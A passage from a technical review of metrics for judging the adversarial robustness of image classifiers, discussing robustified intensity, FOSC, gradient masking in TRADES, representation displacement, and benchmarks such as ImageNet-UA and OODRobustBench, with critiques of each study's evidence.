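The problem can occur even when two networks make identical predictions. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers that cancel the overall scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis prove that training such a network with a fixed learning rate or with a suitable schedule of rising learning rates gives the same predictions at every step, although the weights become much larger with the rising schedule. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights will then differ between the two networks, even though their predictions are the same under any attack.

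Zhang and Louis object only to measures that change when the network's predictions and test error stay the same. They agree that a measure should change when the predictions do, so a good measure can still respond to the choice of optimiser when that choice affects generalization. They propose that anyone who introduces a measure should test it with different optimisers and learning rates, on datasets of different difficulty, and over time.

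The test over time is the most relevant for a developer who wants to log a measure during training. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, its test error usually changes little, so a good measure should level off too. In the experiments, the path norm slowly declined after this point with SGD and kept rising with Adam. A developer who interpreted a rising path norm as a sign of overfitting would have stopped the Adam run and continued the SGD run, although the two networks had similar test errors.

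## Gradient ratios, attack convergence and hidden representations

*Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2020) introduces robustified intensity, which compares two whole training runs, one adversarial and one ordinary. A path norm or a flatness value, by contrast, describes a network's weights at one moment.

### Robustified intensity

Both runs compute gradients of the loss with respect to the weights in order to update them. At iteration t, He and colleagues take the largest gradient norm from each run and divide one by the other:

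Iₜ = Aₜ / Oₜ

Aₜ = max over images of ‖∇_θ L(θₜ, x + δ, y)‖, in the adversarial run

Oₜ = max over images of ‖∇_θ L(θ′ₜ, x, y)‖, in the ordinary run

Here δ is the worst perturbation of x, and θₜ and θ′ₜ are the weights of the two networks after the same number of iterations. In practice, the maxima cover only the images in a batch and the training attack supplies δ. (The input-gradient norm that Kim and colleagues tested uses gradients with respect to the pixels.)

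The robustified intensity of a run with T iterations is a fourth-power mean of these ratios:

I = ((I₁⁴ + I₂⁴ + … + I_T⁴) / T)^(1/4)

A few large ratios can dominate the fourth-power mean. If nine ratios are 2 and a tenth is 10, the ordinary mean is 2.8 but the fourth-power mean is 5.6. He and colleagues chose the fourth power to simplify a proof about privacy, not for any reason related to robustness.

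With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary run added only about 14% to the training time, taking 7.5 hours compared with about 53 hours for adversarial training. Calculating the ratio only every 100 iterations saved computation and still gave 800 values per run.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 10/255 and ℓ2 limits from 0 to 300/255. In all four series, robustified intensity rose with the training limit, and accuracy on adversarial examples rose with robustified intensity. They show this with fitted curves but give no correlation coefficient.

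The main problem is that the networks within each series differ only in their training limit. A larger limit generally makes a network more robust to a given attack and also raises its robustified intensity, so robustness and robustified intensity would rise together even if the gradient ratio contained no other information about robustness. The developer sets the limit and could rank the networks by it without a second run. A better test would keep the limit fixed and vary something else, such as the architecture or the number of epochs.

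It's also unclear how He and colleagues measured accuracy. The only attack they describe is eight-step PGD with steps a quarter as long as the limit, and they don't state a separate limit for testing. They probably tested all the networks in a series at one fixed limit, because accuracy would normally have fallen as the limit grew if they had tested each network at its own training limit. Either way, they didn't use a stronger attack such as AutoAttack, so the experiment provides little evidence about robustness to unseen attacks.

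Their theorems relate robustified intensity to privacy and generalization, so they don't fill this gap. Under some assumptions about the noise in the gradients, a higher intensity gives a weaker privacy guarantee and a looser bound on the generalization error. In the experiments, networks with a higher intensity did have a larger difference between training and test accuracy, and it was easier to guess whether a particular image had been in their training data. The training limit might explain these correlations too.

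The ratio can also grow when nothing has changed in the adversarially trained network. Once the ordinary network fits nearly all of its training images, its gradients on most batches are small, which shrinks the denominator.

### How far the attack has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a measure that needs only one run. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how much further the training attack could apparently raise the loss. Let x′ be the image that PGD produces from x, and let g be the gradient of the loss at x′ with respect to the pixels. Then

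FOSC(x′) = max over z in the ball of (z − x′) · g

This is the largest further rise in the loss that a linear approximation at x′ would predict for any move that stays inside the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball it simplifies to

FOSC(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. FOSC is never negative, and a lower value means that the attack has converged better.

For example, take an image with two pixel values, ε = 1 and g = (3, 4), so ε‖g‖₁ is 7. If PGD has raised both pixel values by 1, the second term is also 7 and FOSC is 0. If it has raised the first value by 1 but the second by only 0.5, FOSC is 7 − 5 = 2. If it has raised the first value by 1 and lowered the second by 1, FOSC is 7 − (3 − 4) = 8, because the attack has moved the second pixel to the wrong side of the ball.

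FOSC would detect FGSM's failure on the invented margin 1 − 8t + 8t². If the loss is the negative of the margin, its slope is −8 after the full FGSM step, so FOSC is 8 + 8 = 16. PGD with steps a quarter as long stops at t = 1/2, where the slope and FOSC are both 0.

FOSC is zero if every pixel value with a nonzero gradient is already at the edge of the ball in the direction that raises the loss, or if the gradient itself is zero. The second case is a serious limitation because FOSC can then indicate perfect convergence for an attack that has not moved at all. This would happen on Goodfellow's staircase, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and could happen with the network by Pang and colleagues, whose cross-entropy gradients probably vanish. Even when gradients don't vanish, a FOSC of zero doesn't rule out a higher loss elsewhere in the ball.

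### FOSC and final robustness

Wang and colleagues first checked whether FOSC reflects the strength of individual adversarial examples. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, attacked the test images with ten-step PGD, and sorted the resulting adversarial examples by FOSC into 20 groups between 0 and 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy, and the relation was roughly linear. This shows that better-converged attacks on one network are more successful, but the experiment didn't compare different networks.

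They then varied the training attack. With 20 steps, training was most successful at step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4. In the last epoch, the training examples in those runs had FOSC values more concentrated near zero than in the runs with step sizes of ε or ε/8. The loss distributions were almost the same in all these runs, so FOSC distinguished the runs better than the loss did. Changing the number of steps from 10 to 40 made little difference to robustness or to FOSC.

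However, FOSC depends on the attack as well as on the network. For example, ten steps of ε/8 can change a pixel value by at most 1.25ε, but crossing the ball takes 2ε. An attack with a random start will therefore often stop short, which raises FOSC regardless of the network. Developers can use FOSC to notice a badly tuned training attack, but values from differently tuned attacks aren't directly comparable.

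A low FOSC early in training doesn't mean the network is already robust. In Wang and colleagues' runs, FOSC was clearly lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They concluded that strong attacks are unnecessary at the start and may do harm. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, the final network was more robust, and the share of FOSC values below 0.1 late in training rose from less than 30% to more than 35%.

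This led to a training method they call Dynamic, which sets a target for FOSC and lowers it to zero over the course of training. PGD stops working on an image as soon as its FOSC falls below the current target. They compared it with standard adversarial training and with Curriculum, an earlier method that gradually increases the number of PGD steps:

| Training method | FOSC values below 0.1, late in training | PGD-10 accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Carlini–Wagner accuracy |
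|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | under 30% | 44.39% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Curriculum | over 30% | 45.54% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Dynamic | over 40% | 48.06% | 42.40% | 37.26% |

Wang and colleagues describe the FOSC values as well aligned with final robustness. They are for both PGD attacks, but under the Carlini–Wagner attack Standard did better than Curriculum. Dynamic's advantage over Standard also fell from 3.7 points under PGD-10 to 0.9 under Carlini–Wagner. On a WideResNet, its advantage over the network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 2.9 points under PGD-20 to 0.5 under Carlini–Wagner. FOSC thus predicted results best for attacks similar to the training attack. With only three methods, however, swapping a single pair changes any ranking considerably.

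### Gradient masking in TRADES

FOSC is better supported as a warning sign than as a way of ranking methods. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, logged FOSC on validation images after every epoch and tested the selected checkpoints with AutoAttack. In TRADES, the training attack perturbs images to increase the difference between the network's clean and attacked outputs. The weight updates then reduce this difference, which the loss penalizes with a coefficient β. A network can therefore lower its loss by making the attack's gradients unhelpful.

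This happened in many runs but not in all. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 ten times with β = 3 and the same settings, changing only the random seed. In seven runs, accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They called these runs unstable. The averages for the selected checkpoints were:

| Runs | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
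|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Same seeds as the unstable runs, repaired | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

A developer who compared seeds by PGD-10 accuracy would have preferred the unstable runs, although they were about seven points worse under AutoAttack. PGD-10 overstated the accuracy of the unstable runs by 14.7 points and that of the regular runs by 4.3 points.

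In an unstable run, FOSC rose sharply from epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD-10 fluctuated only slightly. Step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS) also changed sharply in that epoch. SGCS is the average cosine similarity between the signs of the gradients at each pair of steps in a PGD attack. It falls when the attack keeps changing direction. GradAlign and PertAlign make a similar comparison between just two points.

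The unstable run also had epochs in which training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, another sign that the attack was failing. In epoch 102, the weight gradient of the TRADES penalty spiked in several batches while that of the ordinary cross-entropy loss stayed fairly stable, so the instability seems to come from the penalty.

If FOSC exceeds a threshold after an epoch, Li and colleagues' repair is to exclude that checkpoint from selection and add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They got the idea for the noise from runs that recovered by themselves. In one, FOSC dropped almost to zero at epoch 142 just as clean training accuracy dipped, and the recovery seemed to come from an unusually large weight update.

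With the repair, the seeds that had produced unstable runs reached nearly the same AutoAttack accuracy as the regular runs. This is good evidence that FOSC can identify checkpoints whose PGD scores are misleading, as judged by a stronger attack within the same perturbation set. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting checkpoints and how much from the noise.

FOSC adds little computation here because the developer already runs PGD on validation images, and FOSC needs only the gradient at the end of that attack. Running Square Attack on the same images would detect the problem more directly but take far more computation.

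The experiment doesn't show that FOSC gives advance warning. Li and colleagues measured FOSC once per epoch and ran AutoAttack only on selected checkpoints, so FOSC may rise as robustness falls rather than before. They also don't report a false-alarm rate for the threshold. A suitable threshold probably depends on the loss function, the dataset and ε, which all affect gradient size.

The instability occurred in more than one setting, but its frequency varied with β and the dataset. At the same batch size and learning rate, all ten CIFAR-100 runs with β = 1 were unstable and none with β = 6 were. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs with β = 1 was unstable, and none with larger values were. Lowering the learning rate during training did not eliminate the instability. With that schedule, the CIFAR-100 networks trained with β = 1 averaged 28.80% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack.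 With β = 3, PGD-10 accuracy was almost the same, at 28.49%, but AutoAttack accuracy was 22.86%.

### Loss, gradients and failures along a PGD attack

FOSC uses only the end point of an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* examines the whole path of a 20-step PGD attack to see whether its shape distinguishes more robust networks from less robust ones. The networks are small, with two convolutional layers, and classify the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. One trained on clean images only, and two trained on a mixture of clean and PGD examples, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1:

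| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy, ε = 0.1 | PGD-20 accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

These accuracies are for the strongest of three random starts. For the paths, the study uses a single start and 3,000 test images per network, all of which the network classifies correctly without an attack. At each step it records three things:

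- the cross-entropy loss;
- the cosine similarity between the current gradient and the one before it;
- whether the network has made its first mistake, which gives the number of steps to failure.

The loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were very similar, with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440 after 20 steps. But the networks' accuracy at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 points, so the paper concludes that the loss curve is not a reliable sign of robustness.

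This comparison is unfair to the loss, because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies were only 2.3 points apart and similar losses would be expected. The result does show that neither loss nor accuracy at ε = 0.1 would have predicted how differently the networks behave under the larger perturbations allowed at ε = 0.2. But it doesn't show that loss is worse than accuracy at describing robustness to attacks at ε = 0.1.

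At the first step, average gradient alignment was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, although the abstract describes the two networks' alignment as quantitatively similar. The more robust network had the lower value. In the TRADES runs, low similarity between gradients was instead a sign of masking, though the measure used there, SGCS, differs from alignment in that it uses only the signs of the gradients and compares all pairs of steps. A developer therefore can't interpret low alignment without also knowing whether the attack still works.

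According to the paper, the number of steps to failure separates the networks most clearly. The clean-trained network mostly fails at the first step. The network trained at ε = 0.1 fails at many different steps, and the one trained at ε = 0.2 withstands the whole attack on many images.

Some of this separation follows from the definition of steps to failure. The share of images that never fail during the 20 steps is essentially robust accuracy under that attack, so the measure combines robust accuracy with some information about timing. Because it comes from running PGD, it is as misleading as PGD accuracy when a network masks its gradients.

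The accuracies also suggest that the difference between the two adversarially trained networks should be modest. About 85% of the images that one network classifies correctly stay correct under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with about 89% for the other (PGD accuracy divided by clean accuracy). The timing of the remaining failures might still be informative, for instance by predicting which network would do better under a longer attack or at a larger ε, but the study doesn't test this separately.

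The study repeats its experiments with three random seeds, but it covers only one small architecture, one dataset and three ways of training. It doesn't use AutoAttack, and it records the paths only after training has finished. A developer who already runs PGD on validation images could record them during training with little extra computation. But there is no evidence yet that adding the paths would help developers choose a better checkpoint than PGD accuracy alone.

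### Movement in hidden representations

An attack changes the values that a network computes internally as well as its final answer. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this change in the last hidden layer, which has 64 units in their networks. Each image then has a representation h(x), a list of 64 numbers. Two of their measures are:

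displacement = average of ‖h(x) − h(x + δ)‖ / median distance between clean representations

neighbour recovery = share of attacked images whose clean original is among the ten nearest clean representations

Dividing by the median distance makes displacement comparable between networks whose representations have different scales. If the attack moves a representation by 2 on average and the median distance between clean images is 10, displacement is 0.2. A robust network should have low displacement and high recovery. A third measure tests whether the clean and attacked representations could come from the same distribution.

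They trained 48 small, fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three were trained on clean images, and the other 45 were trained with one of three single-step attacks, using five perturbation sizes and three random seeds for each attack. The attacks add ε · sign(g), ε · g/‖g‖₂ or ε · g/‖g‖∞ to the image, where ε is the perturbation size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The first attack is FGSM, and the other two scale the gradient to a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

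When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network with its own training attack, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. But averaged over all three attacks, those networks had the highest displacement and the lowest recovery at the three largest perturbation sizes. At the second-largest size, their displacement was 0.153 and their recovery was 55%. The FGSM-trained networks did best on both measures. The paper calls the two rankings opposite, which is a slight exaggeration, since FGSM-trained networks ranked above ℓ2-trained ones in both.

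### Attacks of unequal strength

The disagreement arises mainly because the ℓ∞ attack is weak. It moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full ε and moves the others in proportion to their gradients. If the gradient is (4, 1) and ε is 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels by 0.1 and 0.1, while the ℓ∞ attack changes them by 0.1 and 0.025. Both perturbations are in the same ℓ∞ ball, but FGSM's is larger in Euclidean length. At the second-largest size, the average length was 1.33 for FGSM and 0.32 for the ℓ∞ attack.

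The ℓ∞-trained networks thus trained against an easy attack and then took an easy test. Accuracy under a shared attack gives a very different picture. These are the results at the second-largest perturbation size (ε = 16/255 for FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack, and 1 for the ℓ2 attack):

| Training attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under the ℓ2 attack | Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
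| None | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
| FGSM | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| ℓ2 | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

In every column, the ℓ∞-trained networks have the lowest accuracy of the three adversarially trained groups, and the same is true at the neighbouring sizes. They look best, at 82.1%, when each network is tested against its own attack. Under FGSM, accuracy ranks the three groups in the same order as displacement. The conflict therefore comes mostly from an unfair accuracy test, and a developer could have resolved it by attacking all the networks in the same way.

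Ismalej and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that representation measures make it easier to compare networks across attacks. However, displacement also depends on how far the attack moves the image, and therefore on attack strength. Their comparison between training methods is fair because they average over the same three attacks for every network, but averaging accuracy over those attacks would be just as fair.

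Displacement is somewhat informative about robustness. No adversarially trained group had a higher displacement than the clean-trained networks under any attack or at any perturbation size. But the size of the difference can be misleading. Under FGSM at the largest perturbation size, ℓ∞ training reduced displacement by 28%, from 0.414 to 0.300, but reduced the loss of accuracy by only 16%, from 85.6 to 72.1 points.

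The experiment has no strong held-out attack that could show which ranking is right. All its attacks take a single step, and displacement and accuracy are measured on the same perturbations, so neither would reveal a weakness that single-step attacks miss. This matters most for the FGSM-trained networks, which are more accurate under FGSM than under the ℓ2 attack (72.1% against 66.8%), although FGSM does more damage to the clean-trained networks. The FGSM-trained networks may have become robust to ℓ∞ perturbations in general, or only to the FGSM step, as in catastrophic overfitting. A PGD attack within the same ℓ∞ ball would help to distinguish the two.

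The results also depend on how the researchers processed the representations. They used M-PHATE, a method for visualising how networks change, to reduce the 64 numbers to three, and calculated the main results from those three. For the clean-trained networks under FGSM attacks of the second-largest size, neighbour recovery was 25% in three dimensions but 87% with the original 64. Much of the apparent disruption therefore comes from the reduction to three dimensions.

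A developer could log displacement in the original 64 dimensions during FGSM training with little extra computation, because the training already runs the network on both the clean and the attacked images. The three-dimensional version is less practical because computing the embeddings took 35 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for training all the networks. Ismalej and colleagues visualised the representations of clean images over all 50 epochs, but they measured displacement and recovery only after training.

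The small scale is another reason for caution. The clean-trained networks classified only 89% of clean MNIST images correctly, partly because they had so few training images. Robust overfitting, gradient masking and architecture could all affect hidden representations differently in a large network for colour photographs. A more informative experiment would measure displacement on successive checkpoints of such a network and test whether it predicts AutoAttack accuracy better than ordinary PGD accuracy does.

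## Robust accuracy as a predictor for other kinds of perturbation

Accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack usually measures robustness to the kind of perturbation used in training. An attacker could instead warp an image, shift its colours or cover it with fake snow. Worst-case accuracy under these changes can be higher or lower than accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack.

### Attacks made from fog, snow and warping

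In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA from attacks of this kind. Random fog or snow does little harm to a classifier. Their attacks therefore use gradients to find the most harmful version of each effect:

- JPEG changes the frequency coefficients that the JPEG format stores, then decodes the picture.
- Fog adjusts the parameters of an algorithm that draws fog.
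- Snow adjusts the brightness and direction of snowflakes.
- Gabor covers the image with striped noise and adjusts the stripes.
- Elastic shifts the contents of the image by small, smoothly varying distances.

They added ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (an ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes) and trained 48 networks against the eight attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then tested the finished networks with 200-step attacks, each aimed at a random wrong class. The resulting accuracies are somewhat higher than they would be against an attacker who accepts any wrong class, because that attacker has an easier task.

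### Unforeseen Attack Robustness

An accuracy of 50% is impressive under a strong attack and poor under a weak one. Kang and colleagues therefore compare a network with others that had trained against the attack in question. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) is

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc is the network's accuracy under attack A. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy a standard architecture reaches at that size after training against A. For ℓ∞ attacks of size 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the ATA values are 84.6%, 82.1%, 76.2%, 66.9%, 40.1% and 12.9%, which add up to 362.8. If a network scored 80%, 75%, 60%, 40%, 15% and 2%, its accuracies would add up to 272 and its UAR would be 75. A UAR near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained against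 the attack.

The choice of sizes matters because a network can withstand small elastic distortions and fail on large ones. The range starts at the largest size for which adversarial training keeps accuracy within three points of the 87% on clean images. It ends at the first size for which accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people. Kang and colleagues repeatedly double the size within this range and keep the six sizes whose ATA values best match those for ℓ∞. For Gabor noise, they keep 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600 out of ten candidates.

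The attacks are sometimes only roughly matched in difficulty. At the largest size, the ATA is 64.7% for fog and 12.9% for ℓ∞, so the fog attack never becomes nearly as hard as the ℓ∞ attack. Dividing by the ATA only partly corrects for this.

### Which training attacks transferred

The last column here is the mean UAR over six attacks that these networks had not trained against (ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor):

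| Training attack and size | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | Mean UAR, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 600 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| ℓ2, 1,200 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 4,800 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training against larger ℓ∞ perturbations improved robustness to the unseen attacks up to a size of 4. Beyond 8, the ℓ∞ score kept rising at first while the mean score on the unseen attacks fell. A developer selecting by ℓ∞ score would have chosen the network trained at size 16, which is less robust to the unseen attacks than the one trained at size 4.

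Across the undefended network and the six ℓ∞-trained networks, Kendall's tau between the ℓ∞ score and the mean for the unseen attacks is 0.43. For the ℓ2 score, which comes from an attack these networks were not trained on, tau is 0.81. Across all 13 networks, including the six ℓ2-trained ones, tau is 0.51 for the ℓ∞ score and 0.90 for the ℓ2 score. Running PGD in a second norm on validation images would therefore have exposed much of this overfitting. However, the result comes from one architecture and one dataset, and the ℓ1 attack is closely related to the ℓ2 attack.

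OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a short summary of the research, instead describes ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests as giving very similar information. This is about right for the network trained at ℓ∞ size 4, which scored 72.1 on ℓ∞ and 73.6 on ℓ2, but clearly wrong for the one trained at size 32, which scored 88.1 and 41.9.

Training against other attacks transferred unevenly. With elastic training at sizes 2, 4 and 8, the Elastic UAR rose from 68 to 81 to 91, while the ℓ∞ UAR fell from 37 to 36 to 31. Increasing the size of the ℓ1 training attack raised both the ℓ1 score (from 70 to 87) and the ℓ∞ score (from 50 to 59). ℓ2 training helped substantially against every attack except fog.

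Training against two attacks at once did little to close the gap. Joint ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training took twice the computation of ℓ2 training alone but raised the best mean only from 50.7 to 50.9. Joint ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training did worse on both attacks than ℓ1 training alone at the same ℓ1 perturbation size.

Some networks became more robust to unseen attacks without adversarial training, though their ℓ∞ scores rose little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, raised a ResNet-50's mean score on the unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, but its ℓ∞ score only from 2.7 to 6.1.

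### The larger ImageNet-UA

The 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, includes 19 attacks. Eight are for testing, and developers may use the other 11 to tune their defences. The test attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, and four others that overlay wood-like rings, overlay coloured polygons, shift the colours in horizontal bars, or make parts of the image look coarsely pixelated.

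The new score, UA2, is simply the average accuracy under the eight attacks at a medium size. It no longer divides by the accuracy of networks trained against each attack. These are seven of the ten ImageNet networks that Kaufmann and colleagues list:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
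| ViT-base, ℓ∞-trained | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞-trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |

(Another table in the paper lists 27.7% as DINOv2's ℓ∞ accuracy, perhaps because a number ended up in the wrong column.)

The ℓ∞ attack fools ConvNeXt-V2-large on nearly every image, yet its UA2 is almost twice that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Across all ten networks, ℓ∞ accuracy and UA2 give the same order for 24 pairs and the opposite order for 15, and six pairs tie in ℓ∞ accuracy, so tau is only 0.20. Exceptions are overrepresented in this list because it combines the networks with the best trade-offs and a few ResNet-50 baselines. Among the ResNet-50s, adversarial training clearly raised UA2, so ℓ∞ accuracy may be a better predictor when the architecture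 and training data stay the same.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training. For the two ResNet-50s in the table, the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, under which the ℓ2-trained network keeps 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Without JPEG, their averages are 10.2% and 10.4%. An average over unseen attacks can therefore depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes.

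### OODRobustBench

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested whether such relations hold across 706 finished networks. They changed either the images or the attack:

- In 23 dataset shifts, they ran the training attack on different images. Some came from other collections with the same classes, and the rest had noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage.
- In six threat shifts, they kept the original test images and changed the attack. They used a larger ball, a different norm, a recolouring attack (ReColor), a warping attack (StAdv), and two attacks, PPGD and LPA, that limit an estimate of how different the images look to people.

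For robustness within an ℓp ball, they used an attack called MM5, which is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results. Accuracy under attack dropped by these average amounts, in percentage points:

| Networks | Dataset shifts | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained | 27 | 22 |

For many of the shifts in OODRobustBench, robust accuracy in the original setting had a strong linear relation to robust accuracy under the shift. According to the benchmark's website, the earlier RobustBench analysis found a linear relation for only three shifts, using 39 CIFAR-10 networks of similar design. OODRobustBench covers many more architectures and training methods, which makes the relation much more credible.

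The relation was weak for attacks outside ℓp balls, such as warping and recolouring, and Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that ℓp robustness can't predict robustness to these attacks. In a rough comparison of 20 of their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, tau between original robust accuracy and average accuracy is 0.87 under the dataset shifts, but 0.61 under the six unseen attacks. The 20 networks aren't a random sample, because they include several whose rank changed a lot.

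One of these networks, trained with a method called HE, accounts for 14 of the 37 pairs that are in the wrong order for the unseen attacks. It ranked 70th by original robust accuracy but third when the new settings were included. A network trained with a method called HAT fell from 22nd to 57th. Its robust accuracy dropped by 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of 9 points.

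HE's high score may reflect real robustness, but the benchmark doesn't use adaptive attacks, so the score could also be an overestimate.

### Correct rankings and overstated accuracies

Even where original robust accuracy ranks the networks in OODRobustBench correctly, it can overstate their accuracy under unseen attacks by very different amounts. The network with the highest original robust accuracy in the list has 70.7%, and 35.8% under the unseen attacks. The one with the lowest has 43.3%, and 24.8%. A straight line through these two points is

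accuracy under unseen attacks ≈ 24.8 + 0.40 × (original robust accuracy − 43.3)

Along this line, each additional point of original robust accuracy corresponds to only 0.4 points more accuracy against unseen attacks. The ranking stays the same, but original robust accuracy overstates accuracy against unseen attacks by 18.5 points at the bottom of the line and 34.9 at the top. Li, Wang and colleagues likewise found that networks that were more robust in the original setting lost more robustness under the shifts.

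A developer could use such a line to correct a network's robust accuracy. A network trained with adversarial weight perturbation has an original robust accuracy of 60.1%. The line predicts 31.5% for it, and the measured value is 31.3%. For HE, the line predicts 29.0%, but the measured value is 46.2%. The correction works for networks that resemble those used to fit the line, and networks trained with a new method may not resemble them.

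### Variation in the features

Ismalej and colleagues measured how far an attack moves a network's hidden representations. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) uses a similar quantity, called variation, to limit the loss under an unseen attack.

They treat a network as a feature extractor h followed by a classifier g. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

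V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁ and x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Here N(x) is the set of allowed versions of image x. Variation is the largest distance between the features of any two versions in N(x), averaged over the images.

Let S be the perturbation set used in training and T a larger set that contains it. Suppose that g magnifies distances by at most a factor σ, and that the loss changes by at most M per unit of change in the output scores. The most harmful version of an image in S and the most harmful one in T both lie in T, so on average their features are at most V(h, T) apart. It follows that

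L(T) − L(S) ≤ Mσ · V(h, T)

where L is the expected loss under the worst perturbation in each set. If M and σ are both 1 and the variation is 0.3, the larger set can raise the loss by at most 0.3.

A developer who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T). The theory therefore assumes an expansion function s, an increasing function with s(0) = 0 for which

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

holds for every feature extractor under consideration. For a linear extractor, doubling the radius of an ℓ2 ball exactly doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v works. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove that a linear expansion function exists for linear extractors and ℓp balls, provided the extractor's largest stretching factor isn't too many times its smallest. If S contains only the clean image, then V(h, S) is always 0 and in general no expansion function exists. Whether one exists for deep networks is unknown.

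They did compute variation on checkpoints from during training, using 315 ResNet-18 checkpoints for each of two training attacks, most of them saved every ten epochs. They compared variation over the training perturbations with variation over a larger set and found that all the points lay below a line with a fairly small slope. Any such finite set of points lies below some line through the origin, so only the small slope is informative.

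The experiment compares one variation with another, so it doesn't test whether checkpoints with lower variation are more accurate under unseen attacks, which is what a developer would want to know. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal warn that the bounds can be loose and may predict the loss under unseen attacks poorly. Like the ELLE error, variation is zero for a network that gives the same output for every image.

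### What happens when training reduces variation

They also added variation over the training perturbations to the training loss. In this table, the last column is the share of CIFAR-10 test images on which the network withstands the training attack, a larger ℓ∞ ball, a larger ℓ2 ball, warping and recolouring:

| Network and training attack | Variation penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under training attack | Accuracy under all attacks |
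|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | No | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.33% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | Yes | 85.21% | 67.38% | 11.77% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | No | 82.83% | 47.47% | 2.48% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | Yes | 72.91% | 48.84% | 12.59% |
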